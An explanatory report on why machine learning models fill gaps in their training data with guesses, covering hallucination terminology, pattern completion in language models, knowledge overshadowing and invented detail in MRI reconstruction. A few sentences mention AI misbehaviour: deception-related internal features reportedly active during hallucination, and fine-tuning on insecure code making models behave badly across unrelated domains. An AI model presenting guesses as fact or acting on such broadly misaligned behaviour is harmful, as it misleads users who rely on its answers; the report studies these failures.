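# How machine learning models fill gaps in their training data with guesses, and how those guesses can be tested

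## What training data leave out, and the argument about guesses

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. Other models learn from photographs, medical scans or the measured structures of proteins.

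Even a very large training set leaves out most people's birthdays and everything that happened after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the developers stopped collecting data. A gap is a question whose answer is neither stated in the training data nor implied by them. Models answer these questions anyway, usually as fluently as any others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

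Few users would want models to stop filling gaps, because the same process lets a model complete a sentence that nobody has written before, or work out that a person who lives in Paris probably speaks French. An alternative is to let the model guess, then test the guesses and keep only those that pass. Whether this can work depends on how the model fills gaps, which gaps it can fill correctly and what tests are available.

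### Why a language model has no blank

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, which are described in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure is designed to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The lower the probability the model gives to a training text, the more that text adds to the loss.

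OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of the training text is labeled as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language. Truth affects the result indirectly, to the extent that true statements make text easier to predict.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. In post-training, developers train it further, typically with human ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant.

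Neither stage gives the model an empty cell of the kind a spreadsheet has. Its last step takes a score z for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w | text so far) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this step token by token gives a probability for every continuation of every text. "I don't know" is one of these continuations, and the model prints it only where training has made it likely. In a test posted on an AI safety forum, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 completed a sentence about Russia's president in 2080 with the name Sergei Ivanov. The post-trained version answered that it did not know, because post-training had changed which continuation was probable.

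### Inductive bias and calibration

Where the training data do not settle a question, the output depends on what machine learning researchers call inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some completions of the data over others that fit equally well. Suppose a learner is given the numbers 2, 4, 6. If it prefers straight lines, it will continue with 8. Infinitely many other curves fit the same three points exactly but continue with a different number.

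Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, showed how one such preference can give both good and bad results. They trained five language models on facts about fictitious people. Every person's record contained one fact, such as where the person lives, but only a fifth of the records contained a second fact that went with it. The models then had to supply the missing fact. They correctly inferred that Raul speaks French when the pairing matched the real world, but they inferred in the same way that Raul codes in Java when the pairing was arbitrary. The models ranked candidate answers, with 0 as the top rank. The expected answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real pairings of city and language, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the fictitious pairings, so the tendency was weaker for the fictitious pairings and in one case hardly visible.

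"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for the Java answer, because residence and programming language did go together in the new records, and a statistician with no other information would have made the same guess. The answer is nonsense because of a fact about the world that those records did not contain. For a one-layer model simple enough to analyse, Huang and colleagues trace the behaviour to gradient descent, the standard optimisation procedure. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent favours those with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's complexity. Methods of tensor completion, which fill in the missing entries of a table with several dimensions, often use a similar preference.

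Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Calibration alone does not make her useful, because she would also be well calibrated if she announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration of this kind. If the texts that a model rates as likely make up a larger share of its own output than of real text, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the loss, so training has not yet minimised it. Kalai and colleagues give this argument in mathematical form and reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But these probabilities are internal to the model,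 and the text a reader sees does not show whether a date had a probability of 0.3% or 99%.

### The argument in steps

The case for testing guesses runs as follows.

1. Training data are incomplete: some questions they neither answer nor settle by implication.
2. A trained model still produces an output for every input.
3. At a gap, the model's inductive bias determines how it fills the space.
4. Some of the resulting guesses are true and useful, and many are nonsense.
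5. Nothing guarantees that the output shows which are which.
6. A good system would therefore test its guesses and discard the false ones.

The whole argument seems to have no canonical statement, and it would be a mistake to credit it to one inventor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that gaps in knowledge are inevitable when training data are not exhaustive. Huang and colleagues claim that the same mechanism produces both useful and useless guesses. Barros (2025) comes closest to the full argument in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, a theoretical essay without experiments. He argues that prediction fills gaps in both minds and machines, that a language model has no built-in way to verify its output, and that minds and machines both need some form of error correction.

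The steps in this argument differ considerably in the support they need. Training data are incomplete almost by definition, since any finite collection omits something, but how often people's actual questions fall in the gaps has to be measured. The formula above implies that the model always has an output, though this holds only for the bare model, and a product built around one can refuse or look things up. The claim about inductive bias is also nearly true by definition, because the term means whatever determines the answer when the data do not. (Chance also affects the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays because each run samples afresh from the probabilities.) Researchers have to find out which guesses a given bias favors.

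"Many are nonsense" is an empirical claim. The Raul experiment shows that both kinds of guess occur in models with seven to nine billion weights, on invented records. It doesn't measure the proportion of each kind in ordinary use, which surely varies with the type of question.

It is hard to dispute that nothing guarantees a visible difference. The stronger claim, that no signal exists at all, is false for base models whose probabilities track how often they are right. Much of the practical question is therefore whether anyone can access that signal.

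The recommendation to test and discard depends on two premises missing from the list. Some available test must distinguish true guesses from false ones reasonably well, and removing the errors must be worth losing the true guesses discarded with them. Kalai and colleagues found this tradeoff in 2026 when they tried a very simple test on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

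Barros goes further than the argument requires and suggests that a system that never hallucinates never infers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues countered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it also hardly infers anything, so Barros could accept the example with little change to the argument. Most of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish making a guess from presenting it as fact. A model does have to guess to infer what its training data leave out, but testing the guess or abstaining can still stop a false one from reaching the reader.

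### Guess, hallucination, confabulation

A *guess* is content that a model infers to fill a gap in its training data, whether that content is true or false. A *hallucination* is any plausible but false statement that a model presents as true, whatever its cause. A *confabulation* is a hallucination that arises because the model fills a gap instead of indicating that the gap exists. Raul's French is a guess but not a hallucination. When a model repeats a popular misconception from its training data, that is a hallucination but not a guess, because the data contained an answer, though a wrong one.

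Researchers use these words in different ways. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues reasonably argue that the word should be reserved for confident errors, because these give the reader no cue to check them.

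"Confabulation" is used even less consistently. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), reserve it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes gives the correct target of the drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite case, an error that persists, with no expression of uncertainty, when they rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If any variant brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the knowledge was accessible. By that rule the wrong answer about sotorasib is a semantic illusion. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic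 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use "confabulation" for an answer given without sufficient knowledge, and treat inconsistency between repeated answers as a result of that lack. This report's use is closest to theirs, although a gap in the training data can also produce the same wrong answer every time.

### The clinical comparison

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. The philosophical paper *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after frontal brain damage. Asked how long he has been married, he says 4 months, though it has been 30 years. Asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry sincerely believes these answers, which fill gaps in his memory with hypotheses that are plausible given what he still knows.

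Some theorists define confabulation without requiring it to be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, says the defect is a missing causal link between the apparent memory and the past, and *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same confabulatory process can also produce accurate results. These philosophers call such cases veridical confabulation, which corresponds to a guess that happens to be true.

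According to de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the comparison between people with memory gaps and language models holds for observable behaviour. Both fill in what is missing, keep the result coherent, and do worse when asked leading questions. The comparison fails for the underlying mechanisms. A patient like Henry has lost access to a life he lived, whereas a language model has no remembered life, no awareness and no executive control over recall. Its "memory gaps" are limits of its training data or of what its weights encode.

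Some memory researchers propose that the healthy mind has an "editor" that checks what it recalls against earlier memories and the task at hand, and that confabulation occurs when this editor fails. On this account, everyone's memory produces false candidates, but patients who confabulate lack the check that would catch them. De Boer and colleagues suggest a similar design for AI systems, in which one unit generates output and another controls it. The analogy is a reason to try this design, but it doesn't show that the design works.

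### The dispute over names

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, made an early case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, repeats their main complaint that "hallucination" places the error in perception, when a chatbot perceives nothing. Sui and colleagues add in *Confabulation* (2024) that the newer word carries less stigma and also fits healthy people, who routinely embellish what they recall. In an exchange of letters covered in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, Brender agreed that "hallucination" should go but objected that defining "confabulation" by the absence of intent to deceive still suggests a thing with intentions.

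The blogger Scott Alexander rejects psychiatric terms such as "hallucination" altogether. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) he compares a model to a pupil in an exam that does not penalise wrong answers. He argues that writing "John Smith" for every unknown name would be right perhaps once in 10,000 times, which is better than leaving a blank, and that only embarrassment stops people from doing it. The comparison fits exams of that kind, which developers do use to grade models. It fits pretraining less well, because cross-entropy penalises the wrong guesses that Alexander says go unpunished. Any probability a model gives to wrong tokens is no longer available for the right one.

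Alexander first meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" because, he reports, researchers see features related to deception become active inside a model while it hallucinates. Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to give. Readers also pointed out that people's brain activity can differ between true and false memories that they vouch for equally, so an internal difference does not by itself make an answer a lie.

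AI researchers have made two more proposals in forum discussions. One defines hallucination as an inference that the prompt neither supports nor asks for. This definition suits summaries, where invented content is a fault, and it rightly exempts fiction. It works less well for factual questions, which ask for an answer that their wording cannot support. It also does not depend on whether the answer is true.

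The other proposal, that hallucinations in a base model are just incorrect predictions, has some merit, since a base model's task is to match the distribution of text. But a good prediction can still produce a false sentence. Suppose a base model's training data don't include a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. That prediction is as good as the data allow, but a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

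## How a language model completes missing facts from patterns

Many missing facts, unlike a stranger's birthday, resemble facts in the training data, so a model can use a pattern to fill them in. A table of film ratings out of ten, with one rating missing, shows how.

| | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | ? |

A common way to fill the empty cell is to choose the number that gives the table the lowest rank, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row. Ben rated the first film one and a half times as high as Ann did, so for the table to have rank one, his rating for the second film must be one and a half times her 4, which is 6. This guess is right if everyone rates the second film twice as high as the first, but far too high if the second film is a musical and Ben hates musicals.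 We can't tell from the three known ratings whether he does.

Other preferences lead to different guesses. A learner that minimises the sum of the squared entries (the square of the Frobenius norm) fills the empty cell with 0. A learner that minimises the nuclear norm fills it with 2. The nuclear norm is the total strength of the separate rank-one patterns that add up to the table, whereas rank is only the number of these patterns. The nuclear norm of this table is 7 with a 2 in the empty cell, about 7.3 with a 0 and about 8.1 with a 6. All three learners reproduce the known ratings exactly and differ only in the rating they fill in for the film that Ben has not rated.

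### Empty cells in a language model

Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, treats a language model as a program that completes a much larger table. For three-word sentences, Wong imagines a block of cells, called a tensor, with one cell for every possible triple of words. Each cell records how often its triple occurs in the training text. Almost all the cells hold zeros, because most triples never occur.

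Training constrains only some of the cells. If the text contains "mouse eats cheese", training raises the probability of "cheese" after "mouse eats" and, since probabilities add up to one, lowers that of other words there. So for each opening pair that occurs in the text, the data determine a whole line of cells, including the zeros. If an opening pair never occurs, the loss has no term for it, so the model can assign any probabilities there without penalty. Wong calls a triple an "artifact" if it is absent from the training data but the model predicts its last word with high probability.

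Wong counted artifacts in toy versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, using a probability threshold of 95%. Across 400 sets of random triples, the same small model produced 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as there were triples to learn. He then trained 165 models of different sizes on one set of 29 triples, and the smaller models produced more artifacts. Wong's explanation is that a small model can only represent a tensor of low rank, and lowering the rank often means filling empty cells, just as changing Ben's 0 to a 6 lowers the film table from rank two to rank one. But even the larger models produced more than ten artifacts per training triple, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

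Because the triples were random, no completion could be right or wrong. The counts measure how readily a tiny model confidently fills empty cells, but not how accurately it fills them.

Wong uses two examples to show how a language model completes missing facts from patterns. A model that has learned from sentences about mice eating cheese may complete the ungrammatical openings "mouse eat" and "mice eats" with "cheese", which would satisfy most people who typed them. Wong then keeps the structure of the data but replaces the words with names and a family relation. The model now produces "Jack John siblings" and "Jane Jill siblings", and if Jack is John's father, the first of these is a hallucination. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so the model has no way to tell them apart, which is the reasoning behind the slogan in Wong's title.

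On this account, only more data can rule out a bad artifact. The training text might happen to contain "Jack John friends", or developers might add a special token for "unsupported" and train the model to print it after some of the pairs that never occur. They could not cover all such pairs, and if they chose carelessly, they would lose the useful guess about cheese along with the bad one about siblings. Wong compares this with film recommenders, which often use low-rank completion on purpose, since a recommender that left every empty cell at zero would never recommend anything.

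He acknowledges that the paper is a statement of opinion with no proofs, and that he does not know whether the trends hold in full-sized models. Nobody can count the artifacts in such a model, since that would mean running it on every possible sentence. The account leaves out errors that a model copies from its training data and errors caused by failing to learn the data properly. He also concedes that the slogan is "in some sense vacuously true" if both words just mean predictions outside the training set.

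The picture still partly applies to large models. A prompt of a few dozen words has usually never occurred in the training text, so nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to input that the data did not directly cover. Most of these responses are fine, so the way models fill these gaps must match the world fairly well.

### A rule learned from four people

In the experiment with Raul, Huang and colleagues in effect gave full-sized language models a table like this to complete. The 100 invented people fell into five groups of 20, each with its own city and language, such as Berlin and German. The training sentences gave everyone's city, but they gave the language of only four people in each group. The models had to rank the possible languages for the other 16.

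Huang and colleagues repeated this with languages assigned to the wrong cities (Berlin with French, Tokyo with Marathi). They also used three arbitrary links: country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to taste in music. The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern (0 is best).

| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
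|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A random ordering of the ten candidates, the five first facts and the five second facts, would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer must be a language would average 2. Qwen's 4.55 for wrong languages therefore shows no learning of the rule, and Mistral's 2.10 is about what a model would get from learning only the type of answer. Ten of the twenty scores for false or arbitrary links are below 1, which is good evidence that the model learned the rule in those cases. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and link and reported the one with the best test result, so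 the table shows what these models can learn in favourable conditions.

In a second version, Huang and colleagues used real names from a public set of trivia questions. They paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, and the training data included both facts for half of the people. The average ranks ran from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. Ranking the ten sports first, in random order, would give an average of 4.5. The uncertainty on Llama's score was larger than the score, but on the whole the effect held with real names and a question-and-answer format.

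Huang and colleagues suggest that the models did best on the true pairing of city and language because they already knew from pretraining which language people speak in which city. The wrong-language column partly supports this explanation, since three of the five models did worst there, where the new rule contradicted what they had learned before. Background knowledge seems to partly filter which new patterns a model learns, though it had almost no effect in Gemma.

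### Why gradient descent extends the pattern

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a single-layer transformer. One stores a certain block of weights as a single matrix, and the other stores it as the product of two matrices, as ordinary transformers do. Both can represent exactly the same functions, and both learned the training facts about 80 subjects without error. The training data included both facts for only a quarter of the subjects. For the rest, the two-matrix version got the missing fact right, while the single-matrix version spread its probability evenly over the 20 possible answers.

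In the version with a single matrix, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. No training sentence links Raul to a language, so the weight between them stays at zero, like the 0 for Ben's second film, because any other value would only add to the sum of squares. In the version with a product of two matrices, gradient descent tends toward a solution with a small nuclear norm. Living in Paris and speaking French form one pattern that four people already share, and extending that pattern to Raul adds less to the nuclear norm than storing his city as a separate pattern.

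A small table reproduces the effect. Give four people the row (1, 1), for a city and a language, and give sixteen people the row (1, ?). If all sixteen get the same number, the nuclear norm is smallest when that number is 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove a matching result for their one-layer model. If m_train people in each group have both facts and m_test people have only the first, the score of the answer that fits the pattern exceeds every rival's score by at least

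min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where 1 is the lead that the solution guarantees for facts in the training data. With four and sixteen people this is again 0.5, so an unstated fact gets at least half the lead of a stated one. The bound is above zero as soon as a single person per group has both facts, which fits with how few examples the large models needed. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the first fact has any causal connection with the second.

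The proof covers one layer with a simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different words, and it assumes some regularity conditions. Huang and colleagues leave deeper models to future work. Nobody has shown that a nuclear norm explains why Gemma identifies Raul as a Java programmer, although Gemma and the model in the proof share the two-matrix structure. The proof does establish that two models with the same data, capacity and perfect training score can differ completely in whether they fill a gap.

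### Whether the Java answer is nonsense

Java was a reasonable guess from the records. If each person's programming language had been chosen at random from five, four people born in the same country would all have the same one with a probability of 1 in 125, and this would happen in all five groups about once in 30 billion attempts. The languages clearly followed some rule. Perhaps the records come from a company with one programming team in each country.

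Huang and colleagues treated the answer that fits the rule as correct, and scored the models by how highly they ranked it, for the arbitrary links as well as the true one. That answer is correct in the invented world, and the invented people don't exist in the real one. The second version used real people, but the training sentences about them were false, so a false conclusion was to be expected.

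"Nonsense" is therefore a poor description of the inference. It would be a mistake, though, to apply the rule outside the records it came from, either by telling a user that people from Brazil code in Assembly or by assuming that a real Brazilian who was never in the records does. The experiment doesn't test whether the models make this mistake, because every question was about someone in the training set.

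Ranks also don't measure confidence. A model that gave one language a probability of 21% and the others a little less would score a perfect 0. The table shows that models lean towards the pattern, but we would also need the probabilities to support the charge that they produce *confident* nonsense.

### Facts that no single document states

By extending patterns in the same way, a model can also recover true information that is scattered over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on sentences about places with names such as "City 50337". The sentences gave only distances and compass directions to known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The distances contained some random error, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't just copy the location of a near neighbour.

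Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there. The model often answered correctly for Paris, the hidden city. Across ten training runs with five hidden cities, it consistently gave a city's correct answer more often when asked about that city than when asked about a different hidden city. No training sentence gave "Paris" as the answer, and the model did not write out any intermediate reasoning.

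Treutlein and colleagues got similar results from other kinds of scattered evidence. After training on single coin flips, models could state whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers x and f(x), they could often write down the function f and compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted. GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that it had formed its conclusion during training. But the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate the ability, and they call it unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

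Enough distances to known cities determine a point on the globe, so the identity of City 50337 was not strictly a gap. The coins are closer to one, because a hundred flips make a bias of 0.7 likely but not certain. Outwardly, the model does much the same thing in both cases and in Raul's. It gives an answer that no document contains, whether the evidence is conclusive, suggestive or merely a coincidence.

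Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a less direct kind of inference called abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross answered only yes or no, always incorrectly, and Axolotl preferred words that begin with a vowel. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking.

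Imran and colleagues then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no earlier replies. The high baseline makes the result less impressive, but the rise is real, and the next most frequent name came up less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o failed the test for Albatross and Axolotl, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed it for all three chatbots. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowel words.

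Axolotl did better in a second experiment, where Imran and colleagues trained the model in seven rounds on replies with more and more vowel words. GPT-4o that had read the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions needed all seven. For the first five rounds, the model that had read the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often than at the start, but this tendency peaked early and then faded. Imran and colleagues can't say whether the fading is evidence against abduction or whether the later training erased what the model had learned about the names.

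Models extend patterns of behaviour as well as facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then acted in general as if it lived in the 19th century. In related experiments, training on insecure code or risky financial advice made models behave badly in many unrelated domains. The 19th-century behaviour was arguably a reasonable inference, because a person who uses only outdated bird names probably comes from another century, and the training data contained nothing to suggest a narrower explanation.

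### When a frequent pattern overrides a rarer fact

In all of these experiments, the pattern supplied a fact that was missing from the training data. A pattern can also displace a fact that the data did contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often each combination occurs. They found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female AI scientists. They also found 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male nurses, and a request for male nurses still produced a woman and several people from football.

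Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a question contains two conditions, such as "female" and "AI scientist", and the model answers as if only the dominant one were there. The model can then blend facts into a false answer even if every sentence in its training data is true.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether imbalance in the training data causes this error by training models on invented facts in controlled proportions. In one task the facts were future events with random dates, and a common kind of event outnumbered a rare kind by 10, 25, 50 or 100 to one. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it answered the common question correctly. For Llama-2-7B this rate rose from 45.7% at ten to one to 70.5% at a hundred to one, even though the rare answers were always in the training data. The rates were higher for questions containing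 "not", at 72.7% and 83.0%, because the model tended to answer as if the "not" were missing.

The rate also rose when the two questions shared more of their wording, which makes sense because the wording that differs is then a smaller share of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models do worse. In the tasks with dates, the smallest model, Pythia-410m, had a rate of 26.3% at a hundred to one, compared with 70.5% for Llama, but these models differ in much more than size. Within the Pythia family, the effect was small. On sequences of random tokens, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest model, close to 78.5% for each of the three middle ones and 82.1% for the largest. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives a formula in which the hallucination rate grows in proportion to the logarithm of relative popularity, of length and of model size. Each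 tenfold increase in one of these would add the same number of percentage points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

They also proposed a remedy that needs no further training. It looks for conditions in the prompt that have too little influence on the answer, then shifts the output away from what the dominant condition alone would produce. This cut hallucinations by 11.2% to 39.4%, depending on the model and the data.

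More recent models make related mistakes. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to choose between them. When the prompt gave the scientists' names but not their profiles, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2, both at their lowest reasoning settings. When the prompt also included both profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

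When a model chose the wrong scientist, it usually had at least part of the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it. Hu and colleagues checked this by asking about the decisive facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both of these extra questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. In each of the eight configurations, the model had both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors.

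Their explanation is that a frequent association from pretraining overrides the fact in the prompt. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more often the misleading association occurred in the pretraining data than the correct one. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, and they present it as describing only certain cases.

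In every configuration Hu and colleagues tested, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. For Claude with little reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% when it was not. These results contradict the simplest version of the idea, that models prefer whoever is better known. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cause must be a more specific association, such as one between a scientist and a prize. They could not measure it because the companies do not publish their training data.

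They also wrote 500 everyday questions that included the fact needed to answer correctly. The idea came from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, presumably because people usually walk such distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why a model can fail to use a fact that is present. A model may contain information about the role that a part of the prompt should play without that information reliably constraining its output. The information has a substantial influence only if its contributions to the output are large enough and add up instead of cancelling each other. This would explain how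 a model can answer a question about a fact correctly and ignore the same fact a moment later.

### Do generalisation and hallucination share one mechanism?

Wong answers yes, as do Huang and colleagues, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests the same. They varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually helps a model generalise. More weight decay led to more overshadowing. Their measure of generalisation also rose, but it is indirect. It records how far different training examples push the weights in the same direction, rather than how many new questions the model answers correctly.

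The results on model size are harder to reconcile. Wong's smaller models produced more artifacts, while Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. If a single tendency to generalise caused both, we would expect size to affect them in the same way. But the two studies count different things. An artifact appears where the training data impose no constraint, whereas overshadowing violates a constraint the data do impose, and Wong explicitly excludes such failures from his account. "Hallucination" covers both, so the claim that one mechanism causes it can be true of artifacts and still leave much of what people complain about unexplained.

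There is a fairly strong case that the same tendency produces both good and bad guesses when models fill real gaps. The models in Raul's experiment went through the same training whether the link was true or arbitrary, and the mathematics of the one-layer model is the same for both. If one tendency does produce both kinds of guess, weakening it should reduce the good ones as well as the bad. Wong predicts this trade-off but has not tested it.

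Longer reasoning can keep some false guesses from reaching the reader. When Hu and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at greater length before choosing a scientist, its error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%. The extra reasoning removed most of the wrong answers without changing the training data or the associations the model had learned from them. GPT-5.2's error rate fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly.

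## Invented detail in images, scans and protein structures

Models that produce images or molecular structures fill gaps too, and for a medical scan we can calculate exactly where the gap is. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly various patterns of stripes, from broad to very fine, are present in a slice of tissue, and a computer adds the stripes together to make an image. Measuring every pattern would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), but patients typically spend a few minutes in the scanner. Hospitals measure only some of the patterns, and software fills in the rest.

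### Detail that a scan does not measure

The usual mathematical description of a scan is

y = Hf + noise

where f is the true image written as a list of pixel values, H is a matrix that describes the scanner, and y is the list of measurements. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images produce the same y. Any two of them differ by something in the null space of H, the set of all images v for which Hv = 0. Adding such a v changes the picture without changing the measurements.

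Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The true image is (9, 1), but (5, 5), (2, 8) and infinitely many other pairs have the same sum. The null space consists of pairs that add up to zero, such as (4, −4). A model trained on images in which the two pixels are mostly equal will return (5, 5). This answer agrees with the measurement and with what the model has learned, but both pixels are wrong by 4, and if the bright pixel was a small tumour, the reconstruction no longer shows it.

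*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) defines invented detail exactly. It splits every image into a part that the measurements determine and a null-space part that they cannot detect. If only the sum of two pixels is measured, the image (9, 1) splits into (5, 5) + (4, −4), where (4, −4) is the null-space part. The hallucination map is the null-space part of the reconstruction minus that of the true image, at every pixel where the reconstruction's null-space part is not zero. If a model returns (2, 8), its null-space part is (−3, 3), and the map is (−3, 3) − (4, −4) = (−7, 7).

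The map is zero for the answer (5, 5), although that answer is wrong. The pseudoinverse, a standard formula that uses no knowledge of what images usually look like, also gives (5, 5), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among all pairs with the sum 10. (The same preference put a 0 in Ben's empty cell.) Bhadra and colleagues wanted the map to show only errors in what a method adds to the pseudoinverse's answer, so it can miss a tumour that a reconstruction has smoothed away.

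A second map covers the part of the image that the measurements determine. If a model returned (6, 6), anyone could add the pixels to get 12 and see that the answer contradicts the scan. The null-space map can't be checked this way, because computing it requires the true image.

Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 images of adult brains, then tested it on simulated scans with two thirds of the measurements missing. The network filled the gaps using what it had learned from the adult images. On new adult brains, it hallucinated less than two methods that had learned nothing from other scans. On children's brains, scanned on different machines, it lost this advantage and produced false structures.

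### Testing reconstructed scans

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for these errors in practice by comparing a reconstruction with a fully measured reference image, one small patch at a time. They calculate how well the two images agree on coarse detail, then on finer and finer detail, and flag the patch if agreement drops while the detail is still too coarse. They set the cutoff beforehand, using errors that experts have marked or that Bhadra's maps have located.

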